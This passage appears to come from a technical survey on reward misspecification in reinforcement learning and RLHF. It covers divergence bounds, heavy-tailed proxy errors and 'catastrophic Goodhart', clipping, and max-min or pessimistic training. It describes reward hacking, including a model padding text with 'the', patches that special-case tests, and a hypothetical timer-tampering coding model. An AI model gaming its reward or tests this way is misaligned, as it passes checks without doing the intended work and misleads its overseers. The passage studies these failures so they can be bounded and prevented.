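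Exponentiating d magnifies its errors, since an error of 1 changes the estimated ratio by a factor of 2.7. The researchers limited the size of the penalty term, because training crashed without a limit, and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². These steps stabilise training but can remove from the estimate the behaviour that matters most to the guarantee. Suppose the trained policy does something 0.5% of the time that the base policy does 10,000 times less often. This adds about 50 to χ², but the trimmed average can leave it out completely. Samples from the base policy would also contain almost no examples of it, so the discriminator would have little data for estimating the ratio. A designer who uses this estimate in Theorem 5.1 therefore gets a useful indication but not a proven bound.

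### A weak base policy limits the improvement

The same inequalities limit both harmful and beneficial changes. Suppose the base policy writes an acceptable patch 1% of the time on every task. A policy with χ² of at most 7.3, as in best-of-16, can write acceptable patches at most 28% of the time, even with a perfect proxy. The maximum is 55% with a KL budget of 1.84, and 16% with a probability ratio of at most 16. To write acceptable patches every time, the policy needs a χ² of at least 99.

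Theorem 5.1 compares the trained policy only with the base policy, so bounding regret also requires knowing how far the base policy is from the best available one. If the base policy is 2 standard deviations below the best and the theorem guarantees an improvement of 0.66 standard deviations, regret can still be 1.34. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every r below 1, there are problems where some policy improves on the base policy by both rewards, but the theorem cannot guarantee improvement for any policy. In other problems with the same r, maximising the lower bound leads to the best policy.

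Designers could treat the improved policy as a new base policy and repeat the process. They would need to estimate r again from the new policy's outputs, because selection by the proxy narrows the range of proxy scores without reducing the errors. In the example with normal rewards, the correlation falls from 0.9 among the base policy's outputs to about 0.75 among the outputs that best-of-16 selects.

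## What if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous?

A KL budget limits the proxy's average error only if very large errors are rare enough under the base policy. Let c = R̃ − R be the error on an output, as before. Errors are light-tailed if the base policy's average of e^(tc) is finite for some t > 0, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every t > 0. Normal and exponential errors are light-tailed. Errors whose probability falls only as a power of their size are heavy-tailed, because e^(tc) grows faster than their probability falls.

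By the dual formula in the previous section, the average error is bounded for every KL budget if the average in that formula is finite for at least one value of t. If there is no such t, the average error can be arbitrarily large under any budget above zero.

### A Pareto example

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for every x ≥ 1, which is a Pareto distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87. Errors above 10,000 occur with probability 10⁻¹² and average 15,000. Suppose also that a policy produces outputs with errors this large 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average proxy reward rises by about 0.01 × 15,000 = 150. If the errors are unrelated to the intended reward, the average intended reward does not change. The policy's KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.01 ln(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 ln 0.99 ≈ 0.22.

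The policy can get the same proxy gain with less KL by choosing larger errors less often:

| Errors chosen | How often | Rise in proxy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁴ | 1% | 150 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| Above 10⁶ | 0.01% | 150 | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ |
| Above 10⁸ | 0.0001% | 150 | 0.00004 | 10¹² |

From one row to the next, the policy moves a hundredth as much probability, while the logarithm of the probability ratio grows only from 23 to 32 to 41. If the errors were exponential with mean 1, the logarithm would grow in proportion to the size of the error. A policy that gained 150 by choosing extreme errors 1% of the time would then require a KL of about 150, and no policy with a KL of 0.22 could raise the average error by more than 0.82.

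The chi-squared bound limits the rise in average error to √χ² times the standard deviation of c. It still holds for the Pareto errors because its proof requires a finite variance but doesn't use an exponential average. For the policy in the top row, the limit is 0.87 × 10⁴ ≈ 8,700, far above the actual rise of 150.

A useful guarantee therefore requires a tight limit on chi-squared divergence. To keep the average error from rising by more than 1, χ² must be at most 1.33, and best-of-4 already reaches 1.29. The limit also restricts improvements. If the base policy shows a desirable behaviour once in 10,000 outputs, a policy within this limit can show it at most 1.2% of the time.

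If the errors have a finite mean but infinite variance, as with a tail of x^−1.5, chi-squared fails in the same way as KL. A cap on probability ratios still works for non-negative errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of measures between these, the Rényi divergences of order α:

D_α(π‖π₀) = ln E_π₀[(π/π₀)^α] / (α − 1)

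The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α grows. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the reward when the reward's tail decays like e^(−x^θ), including the heavy-tailed cases with θ below 1. Pareto tails are heavier than any of these. In their experiments with heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order penalties kept the proxy closer to a "gold" reward, which stood in for the intended one, than a KL penalty did.

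### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of the Pareto result for language models. It assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the base policy. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε. If the intended reward is light-tailed, its average can rise only by an amount that shrinks to zero with the KL divergence. A policy can therefore stay very close to the base policy and reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no improvement in the intended reward. This result does not require the error to be independent of the intended reward.

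The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the usual objective of proxy reward minus β times KL has no maximum for any β, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL than to bring the KL to zero.

They also trained a one-billion-parameter model on a deliberately heavy-tailed proxy. An ordinary reward model supplied the intended reward, and the proxy added an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty to hold the KL near 0.5 and did not clip rewards. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can find such errors, at least when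 a common word triggers them.

The theorems that predict good outcomes need more assumptions. All three results in the table require the error and the intended reward to be independent. The bottom two apply to a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold.

| Optimisation | Further assumptions | Average intended reward |
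|---|---|---|
| KL penalty β falls to zero | Error and intended reward light-tailed, intended reward unbounded, proxy continuous | Grows without limit |
| Threshold rises | P(c > x + 1)/P(c > x) → 0, intended reward unbounded with finite mean | Grows without limit |
| Threshold rises | Error subexponential, intended reward with finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail | Returns to the base policy's average |

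"Subexponential" is a slightly stronger condition than "heavy-tailed". It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. In the last row, a very high proxy score likewise almost always comes from the error, so it carries no information about the intended reward.

Normal distributions illustrate the top row. If the intended reward has variance 1, the optimal policy under penalty β has an average intended reward 1/β higher than the base policy's, regardless of the error's variance. With exponential tails, the penalised objective has no maximum once β is small enough, so the limit in that row requires tails that fall faster than exponentially.

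Independence matters even when every error is light-tailed and averages zero. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the intended reward is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the intended reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from the noisy outputs, so the average intended reward at those scores tends to 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the noisy band a higher intended reward makes a very high score more likely.) If the noisy outputs were those with an intended reward between −3 and −2, the limit would be −2, which is worse than no optimisation.

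### Weak, strong and benign forms

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the proxy and the goal correlate among the outputs with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation approaches zero, making further optimisation useless, and strong if it becomes negative, making further optimisation harmful. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

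When the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation falls to zero very slowly and the goal keeps improving. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal levels off, at 0.90 when the mean error is 0.1.

A power-law error can reverse the improvement. Suppose the goal is again uniform between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ for x ≥ 0.1. The proxy's overall correlation with the goal is high, at 0.96. But for any threshold m of at least 1.1, the average goal among outputs that score above m is m/(2m − 1), which falls towards 0.5 as m rises.

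| Share of outputs kept | Average goal |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 8% | 0.92 |
| Top 0.18% | 0.75 |
| Top 0.04% | 0.67 |
| About one in a million | 0.53 |

The correlation is negative among the highest scorers because a very large error tends to exceed the amount needed to pass the threshold by a wide margin. An output with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass, so it tends to overshoot by more. If the errors were normally distributed, the average goal value in this example would keep rising towards 1.

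El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a share of outputs smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between the proxy and the goal. For ρ = 0.99, this threshold is 14%. The rule assumes power-law errors and a bounded goal, and even then it is only a rough guide. In the example, the threshold is 30%, but the average goal value peaks when about 8% of outputs are kept. If the goal has a heavier power-law tail than the error, the correlation among top outputs approaches 1 as selection tightens, so there is no reason to stop tightening it.

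The worst case requires errors that depend on the goal. One construction uses errors that have mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but heavier tails when the goal is lower. Keeping an ever smaller share of the outputs that the proxy ranks highest then drives the average goal value towards minus infinity. Because the goal's variance is finite, the chi-squared argument still limits the fall for any given share q to at most √(1/q − 1) standard deviations of the goal, which is about 10 for the top 1%.

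They also simulated a recommender system whose proxy underestimated how quickly users' tastes shift towards what they are shown. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the proxy, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score of any version was 56,539. The errors appeared heavy-tailed, although the researchers do not present this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

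Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically and classify outcomes mainly by the average goal. In the benign form, the correlation vanishes but the average goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak form, the average goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The power-law example in the table is strong by the earlier definition because the correlation becomes negative. It is only weak by this one because the average goal falls to 0.5, which is above its minimum of zero.

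When the goal R and the error are dependent but jointly normal, selecting for a higher proxy score R̃ still raises the average goal, provided the goal has a larger variance than the error. Among outcomes with a proxy score above a high threshold m, the average goal is roughly m × Cov(R, R̃)/Var(R̃). The variance condition ensures that the covariance is positive. If it were negative, the proxy would be misleading even before any optimisation.

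Their second case is strong. The goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The error has a power-law tail, exceeding x with probability (η/x)^k, and tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, the average goal is about (η/m)^k, which approaches zero as m grows. They conclude that a lighter tail (larger k) makes the outcome worse.

That conclusion depends on comparing equal thresholds. The share of outputs above m is also about (η/m)^k, so in the limit the average goal value equals the share kept, whatever k is. A developer who keeps one output in a million gets an average goal value of about one millionth. The average is low because large errors are linked to low goal values, and the weight of the tail affects only how high the proxy scores are.

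Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish the first claim, because the strong cases use specially constructed dependence and none of the papers estimates how common such dependence is. The second claim holds for developers who have no access to the intended objective. Developers who can ask people to judge a sample of the highest-scoring outputs can see whether quality has begun to fall, within the range their sample covers.

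### Measurements of reward-model tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has seven billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

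Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which changes tokens step by step to raise the reward and was originally developed to find text that defeats a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's responses, and the logarithm of its probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 and gain only 0.019 in reward. (The paper gives 0.026, which does not match its own figures.) With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring two in a million of the model's ordinary responses.

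These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The measurements were also of the proxy reward, not its error. A light-tailed proxy suggests light-tailed errors, since large errors would make the proxy heavy-tailed too unless the intended reward cancelled them, but it does not suggest that the errors are independent of the intended reward. Earlier experiments with small reward models found over-optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains it.

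There is little evidence on newer reward models. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plots 5,000 scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails closely follow a normal curve. But a sample of 5,000 contains almost no information about errors that occur once in a million outputs, and optimisation can make such errors common.

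Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested them on toxicity scores for text from four language models. The estimated parameter is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power law (1/3 for the Pareto example). With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the estimate from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009.

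The scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, so their tails could not be heavy, yet the estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and used a higher threshold, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. The same judgements can therefore appear heavy-tailed or light-tailed depending on the scale and the threshold. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues did not test whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

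Test-based rewards need no such estimate when they are 0 or 1. If the intended reward is also 0 or 1, no error can exceed 1, and a KL budget always gives a finite limit on the gap. The important quantity is then how often bad patches pass the tests. If the reward has no ceiling, errors can be enormous. For example, if a coding model were rewarded for how many times faster its program ran, a program that interfered with the timer could score in the millions.

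### What clipping achieves

Clipping replaces every proxy reward above a cap with the cap. This makes the upper tail light by definition, but the cap has to be low to help. If clipping limits the errors in the Pareto example to 10,000, a policy with a KL of 0.22 can still raise the proxy by 100. With a limit of 100, the same strategy raises it by about 2.4.

Clipping works best together with a KL penalty. The optimal policy under penalty β multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(R̃/β). If the proxy rewards span a range B, no output can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. With B = 3 and β = 0.5, this bound is about 403, so a fault that appears once in a million base outputs can appear in at most 0.04% of the optimal policy's outputs. With β = 0.1, the bound is about 10¹³, which is too large to offer any protection.

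*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which lowering the reward ceiling reduced reward hacking, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The best results came from reward functions that rose quickly at first and then levelled off gradually. A bound alone was not enough, since one bounded function that started slowly and levelled off abruptly still led to reward hacking later in training.

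Clipping does not separate good outputs from faulty ones. A faulty output that would have scored a million now ties with the best correctly scored outputs at the cap, and a policy that produces only such faulty outputs gets the highest possible proxy value. Squeezing rewards into a bounded range with a sigmoid does not change which output best-of-N selects, because the order of the outputs stays the same. Clipping can also discard important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped.

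A cap on the proxy also does not limit harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the error can be heavy-tailed even when the proxy is not, because the goal may have a long negative tail. Suppose every patch that passes the tests scores 1, but the damage it does follows the Pareto distribution above. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to passing patches with damage above 10,000 loses about 150 in intended value, with a KL of 0.22 and an unchanged pass rate. Training on the tests does not favor these patches, but neither the cap nor the KL budget prevents the policy from drifting towards them.

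## Can a system be trained against the worst objective its designers might have meant?

The bounds in the previous two sections limit how far a policy can go wrong, whatever method produced it. Designers can also build their uncertainty about the objective into training itself. They describe the objectives they might have meant, which form an uncertainty set U, and look for the policy with the highest value under the least favourable member of the set:

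max over π of min over R′ in U of J(π, R′)

Suppose a team is unsure what a project's maintainers want from a coding model. Under objective R₁, the maintainers want the smallest change that fixes the fault. Under R₂, they also want the surrounding code tidied. The table gives the share of acceptable patches for three policies.

| Policy | Under R₁ | Under R₂ | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
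| Minimal changes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Light tidying | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Restructuring | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.20 |

Optimising the average selects minimal changes. Max-min training selects light tidying, which lowers the average by 0.05 but raises the worst case from 0.30 to 0.55.

If the true objective R is in U, then J(π, R) is at least the minimum of J(π, R′) over U, because R is one of the objectives in that minimum. The team can therefore count on an acceptance rate of at least 0.55. This guarantee holds for any policy whose worst case the team has calculated correctly, even if a better policy exists. Regret can still be large. If R₁ is the true objective, light tidying has a regret of 0.35.

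Max-min training resembles averaging over the objectives with pessimistic beliefs. With a weight of 40% on R₁ and 60% on R₂, the three policies average 0.54, 0.55 and 0.53, so light tidying scores highest. When the lists of policies and objectives are finite and policies may randomise, the minimax theorem guarantees that such weights always exist. However, these weights depend on the values in the table, not on evidence about what the maintainers want.

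The choice also depends on where each objective's zero is set. Adding 0.4 to every value under R₂ leaves the ranking under R₂ unchanged, but the worst cases become 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20, and max-min training now selects minimal changes. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so a common remedy is to measure every objective as a change from the base policy.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimistic algorithms use an uncertainty set centred on the proxy. Suppose that for each policy π the designers know a margin u(π) such that J(π, R̃) and J(π, R) differ by at most u(π). They choose the policy π̂ with the highest J(π, R̃) − u(π). If π* is the best policy by the intended reward, then

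J(π̂, R) ≥ J(π̂, R̃) − u(π̂) ≥ J(π*, R̃) − u(π*) ≥ J(π*, R) − 2u(π*).

Regret is therefore at most 2u(π*), which depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy. The regret bound of Buckman and colleagues also included the proxy's largest overestimate of any policy. The reduced score J(π, R̃) − u(π) never overestimates, so that term cannot add to the regret.

In the earlier example with 1,000 options, the best correctly scored option was worth 0.95, and the proxy gave a worthless option a score of 1. If the designers subtract a margin of 1 from the worthless option's score and 0.02 from the others, the worthless option gets 0 and the best correctly scored option gets 0.93, so they avoid the mistake. If they subtract 0.02 from every score, the worthless option gets 0.98 and is chosen again. The method therefore needs valid margins for the options that the proxy overrates most, and these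 may be the ones with the least data.

### A soft worst case

Developers often estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training several reward models, an ensemble, and checking how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the scores for a response as a probability distribution p over its reward r. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The response's pessimistic score is

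min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)} = −β ln E_p[e^(−r/β)].

This is the KL bound on the proxy gap with the signs reversed. The minimising Q multiplies the probability of each reward by a factor proportional to e^(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ − σ²/(2β).

The formula connects three rules developers already had for combining an ensemble's scores. It approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. The third rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, approximates the formula and matches it exactly when p is normal.

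Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

| β | Soft worst case | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

If all ten models score a second response at 0.6, its score is 0.6 at every β. The disputed response ranks above it at β = 1 but below it at β = 0.25. At β = 0.05, the variance rule gives the disputed response a score far below zero, although no model scored it below zero.

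The soft score can exceed the true reward. If the true reward follows a distribution Q, the definition guarantees only that its expected value is at least the soft score minus β KL(Q‖p). Suppose the two dissenting models are right and the reward is 0. The divergence is then ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and with β = 0.25 the guaranteed minimum is 0.385 − 0.402 ≈ −0.02, just below the true reward. If no model gave the true reward, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

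Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few models give little information about the rest of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. They also set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in RLHF, which leaves one less parameter to tune, though they acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles. Under this choice, a developer who raises the penalty to keep the policy closer to the base policy also makes the reward estimate less pessimistic.

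### Every reward close to the proxy

Karwowski and colleagues, whose stopping rule assumes a limit θ on the angle between the proxy and intended rewards, also derived a method that maximises the worst-case reward. A natural uncertainty set for their geometry contains every reward that has the same length as the proxy and lies within θ of it. In the earlier example on the unit square, where the proxy value was 3a + b and the angle was 37°, the two extreme members of this set are 3a − b and 1.8a + 2.6b. The smaller of these values is highest at a = 1 and b = 0.33, where both are 2.67. The stopping rule stopped at the same point, so it also maximises the worst-case reward in this example.

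In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) define the set of possible intended rewards as all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy, and a fixed mean and standard deviation, under the base policy. Changing the mean or standard deviation does not affect which policy is best, so they fix these at 0 and 1.

The worst member of the set has a simple form. Let Z̃ again be the rescaled proxy, and let g be its average under a new policy π. Every reward in the set equals rZ̃ + √(1 − r²)W, where W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with Z̃. The adversary can choose only W. The ratio of new to old occupancy, minus 1, has a mean square of χ² under the base policy, and its component along Z̃ accounts for g² of this. The average of W under π can therefore fall to −√(χ² − g²) but no further. The guaranteed improvement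 over the base policy, in standard deviations of the intended reward, is

r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Liu and colleagues derive the same expression with Lagrange multipliers. It applies only if π does nothing that the base policy never does.

The new bound uses the same information as Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues, but it is exact and so is never lower. For best-of-N with normally distributed proxy scores and r = 0.9, the guarantee rises from 0.59 to 0.72 at N = 4 and from 0.66 to 0.70 at N = 16. At N = 1,024 it rises from −7.3 to −6.8, the loss that the specially constructed reward in the earlier section produced. Both bounds are positive under the same condition, so the new one certifies no additional policies.

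The formula's penalty is zero for a policy that changes each probability in proportion to the rescaled proxy score. Suppose half of the base policy's patches pass the tests, 40% are acceptable, and r = 0.5. If the developers resample until a patch passes, every passing patch becomes twice as likely. Both g and χ² are then 1, and the intended reward rises by exactly 0.5 standard deviations under every objective in the set. With 40% of patches acceptable, the standard deviation is 0.49, so the acceptance rate rises to about 64%. Favouring some passing patches over others would increase χ² without increasing g, so the max-min policy keeps passing patches in the same proportions as the base policy.

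### Results in the five environments

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used to test ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation). In the table, higher values are better. The intended reward for glucose is in thousands, and the worst-case values use the rescaled reward.

| Environment | Intended reward: base policy | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-min |
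|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, as expected, since it optimises for that. On the intended reward, it did better than ORPO in two environments and worse in three. ORPO had an advantage in this second comparison, because the researchers used the intended reward to tune ORPO's penalty but not to choose r for max-min training.

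Every worst-case value in the table is negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the base policy. The base policy scores zero because its g and χ² are both zero, so an exact solution of the max-min problem could not score below zero. Either training missed the optimum or the estimates of the occupancy ratios were inaccurate. The researchers estimated the ratios with a discriminator network, which they trained much longer than Laidlaw and colleagues had. They still suspect that it failed to recognise rare behaviour in the pandemic and glucose environments.

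The results also depend heavily on r. In the traffic environment, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the trained policy beat the base policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. At r = 0.1, it did worse than the base policy in all four environments for which they report the full range. In the tomato environment, for example, it scored 0.13, while the base policy scored 5.96. They attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution, but failed optimisation is a more likely explanation, because caution alone would have led back to the base policy.

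They selected the r that gave the best worst-case value. This avoids using the intended reward, but r is a property of the proxy, so the value chosen this way may be wrong. They also suggest a safer option, which is to label a sample of the base policy's behaviour and use the lower end of a confidence interval for r. This works when g is positive, because the guarantee then increases with r.

### Pessimism when selecting among samples

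A developer can apply the same idea without retraining the model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how to select a response to a single prompt using an imperfect reward model. It assumes that the reward model's root-mean-square error over the base policy's responses is at most ε. If the true reward has no other restriction, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the worst-case value of a policy π is J(π, R̃) − ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from the base policy. Penalizing this divergence is therefore a form of pessimism about the true reward.

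Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which determines both how many good responses the sample contains and how strongly the selection favours high scores. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that its regret, compared with a policy whose coverage coefficient is C, is at most of the order of

C ln(1/ε)/N + √N ε.

The first term falls as N grows because a good response is more likely to be in the sample. The second rises because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, including one that the reward model badly overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, the terms are 0.1 each at N = 100. At N = 10,000 they are 0.001 and 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. The paper also includes constructed problems in which the actual regret grows with √N, up to logarithmic factors. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, by contrast,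 the intended reward kept rising with N.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy that maximises the expected proxy reward minus β/2 times χ². This policy multiplies the base probability of each response by max(0, (R̃ − λ)/β), where λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the base policy and score them.
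2. Find the λ for which the multipliers average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through responses one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base policy.

Suppose four equally likely responses have scores of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. With β = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.5 and the multipliers are 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. The algorithm returns the top response 62.5% of the time and the second-best 37.5% of the time. With β = 0.05 it always returns the top response, and with β = 1 it does so only 36% of the time.

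No multiplier can exceed 1 + 1/β when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Drawing more samples brings the algorithm closer to its target policy but does not make the selection more aggressive, unlike in best-of-N. Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough, the regret is at most of the order of

√C ε + βC + ε²/β.

With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √C ε, which matches a lower bound for every algorithm up to a constant factor. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, √C ε is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for best-of-N with the best choice of N. This requires roughly 1/β ≈ 320 samples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Choosing this β requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

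Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to compare the algorithm with best-of-8,192 on three sets of mathematics and science questions. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base policy for the weakest and the largest of four reward models, which have 1.4 and 7 billion parameters.

| Questions | Pessimism, 1.4B | Best-of-N, 1.4B | Pessimism, 7B | Best-of-N, 7B |
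|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.9 | −5.6 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −0.7 | −5.6 | 21.1 | 16.2 |
| MATH (advanced mathematics) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

Across all four reward models, pessimism had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best β for pessimism but a fixed N for best-of-N. Pessimism helped most clearly with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N reduced accuracy on two of the three sets. The researchers suggest that best-of-N did well elsewhere because answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case.

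### Shifts in the data

An uncertainty set can also contain data distributions. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train for the worst distribution within total variation distance ρ of the training data, both when fitting the reward model and when optimising the policy. The work by Xu and colleagues mentioned earlier instead optimises the policy directly from preferences.

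At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of comparisons and finds the weights within distance ρ of equal weights that maximize the average loss. It then updates the reward model using those weights. Suppose a batch has ten comparisons, nine with a loss of 0.2 and one with a loss of 2. The ordinary average is 0.38. With ρ = 0.1, the worst weighting moves a weight of 0.1 from an easy comparison to the hard one, which doubles the hard comparison's weight and raises the average to 0.56.

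Mandal and colleagues prove that if the reward is linear in known features and the batches are large enough, the worst-case loss comes within order ε of its minimum after about 1/ε² steps. They tested the method on language models with two and seven billion parameters, training on one preference dataset and evaluating on others. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, with a marked improvement on reasoning tasks.

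Reweighting protects against a shift in how common different prompts and comparisons are. It does not protect against a flaw that is absent from the data, because the algorithm only changes the weights of comparisons that developers have collected. If none of those comparisons includes a patch that special-cases the tests, no weighting can train the reward model to reject one. Reweighting also does not correct mistakes shared by the people who made the comparisons.

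### When the uncertainty set is wrong

The max-min guarantee disappears if the true objective is outside the set. Liu and colleagues show this with a second version of their method, which makes the set much smaller by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In the pandemic environment, the worst case over rewards built from the proxy's features was an improvement of 0.65 standard deviations. When the adversary could use the features of the intended reward, which include political cost, the worst case became a loss of 0.17. In traffic, the corresponding values were 0.20 and −0.12. The policies still improved the intended reward in both environments, but the positive guarantees depended on the false assumption that the intended reward could be built from the proxy's features.

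Widening the set of objectives creates the opposite problem. Suppose the team in the first example can also leave every fault to a human programmer, which is worth 0.25 under any objective. The team then adds an unlikely objective R₃, under which no policy that writes patches scores more than 0.20. Max-min training doesn't take the probability of R₃ into account, so it now selects leaving every fault to the programmer, even though light tidying is worth 0.55 under both objectives the team considers plausible.

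An ensemble can fail without warning because reward models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation across models is then only √0.2 ≈ 0.45, but averaging any number of them still leaves an error with a standard deviation of at least √0.8 ≈ 0.89. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, that error creates no disagreement, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing variance corrects it.

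In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members can fail in the same ways. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein's group also found that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated. In the 2026 RLHF experiment by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble raised the intended reward from 15.97 to 16.12, a smaller gain than either ORPO or max-min training produced.

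### Narrowing the set with feedback

Designers can shrink the set of candidate objectives by asking people about cases where the candidates disagree. In the first example, the team could show the maintainers a minimal patch and a restructured one for the same fault. If the maintainers prefer the minimal patch and this rules out R₂, max-min training selects minimal changes and the guaranteed acceptance rate rises from 0.55 to 0.90. A mistaken answer would rule out the true objective. If answers are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the majority of five is right 94% of the time.

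*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* applies this approach to a proxy that designers wrote by hand. People compare examples of behaviour, and the system learns a correction to add to the proxy. This can require fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, because the proxy may be wrong in only a few situations.

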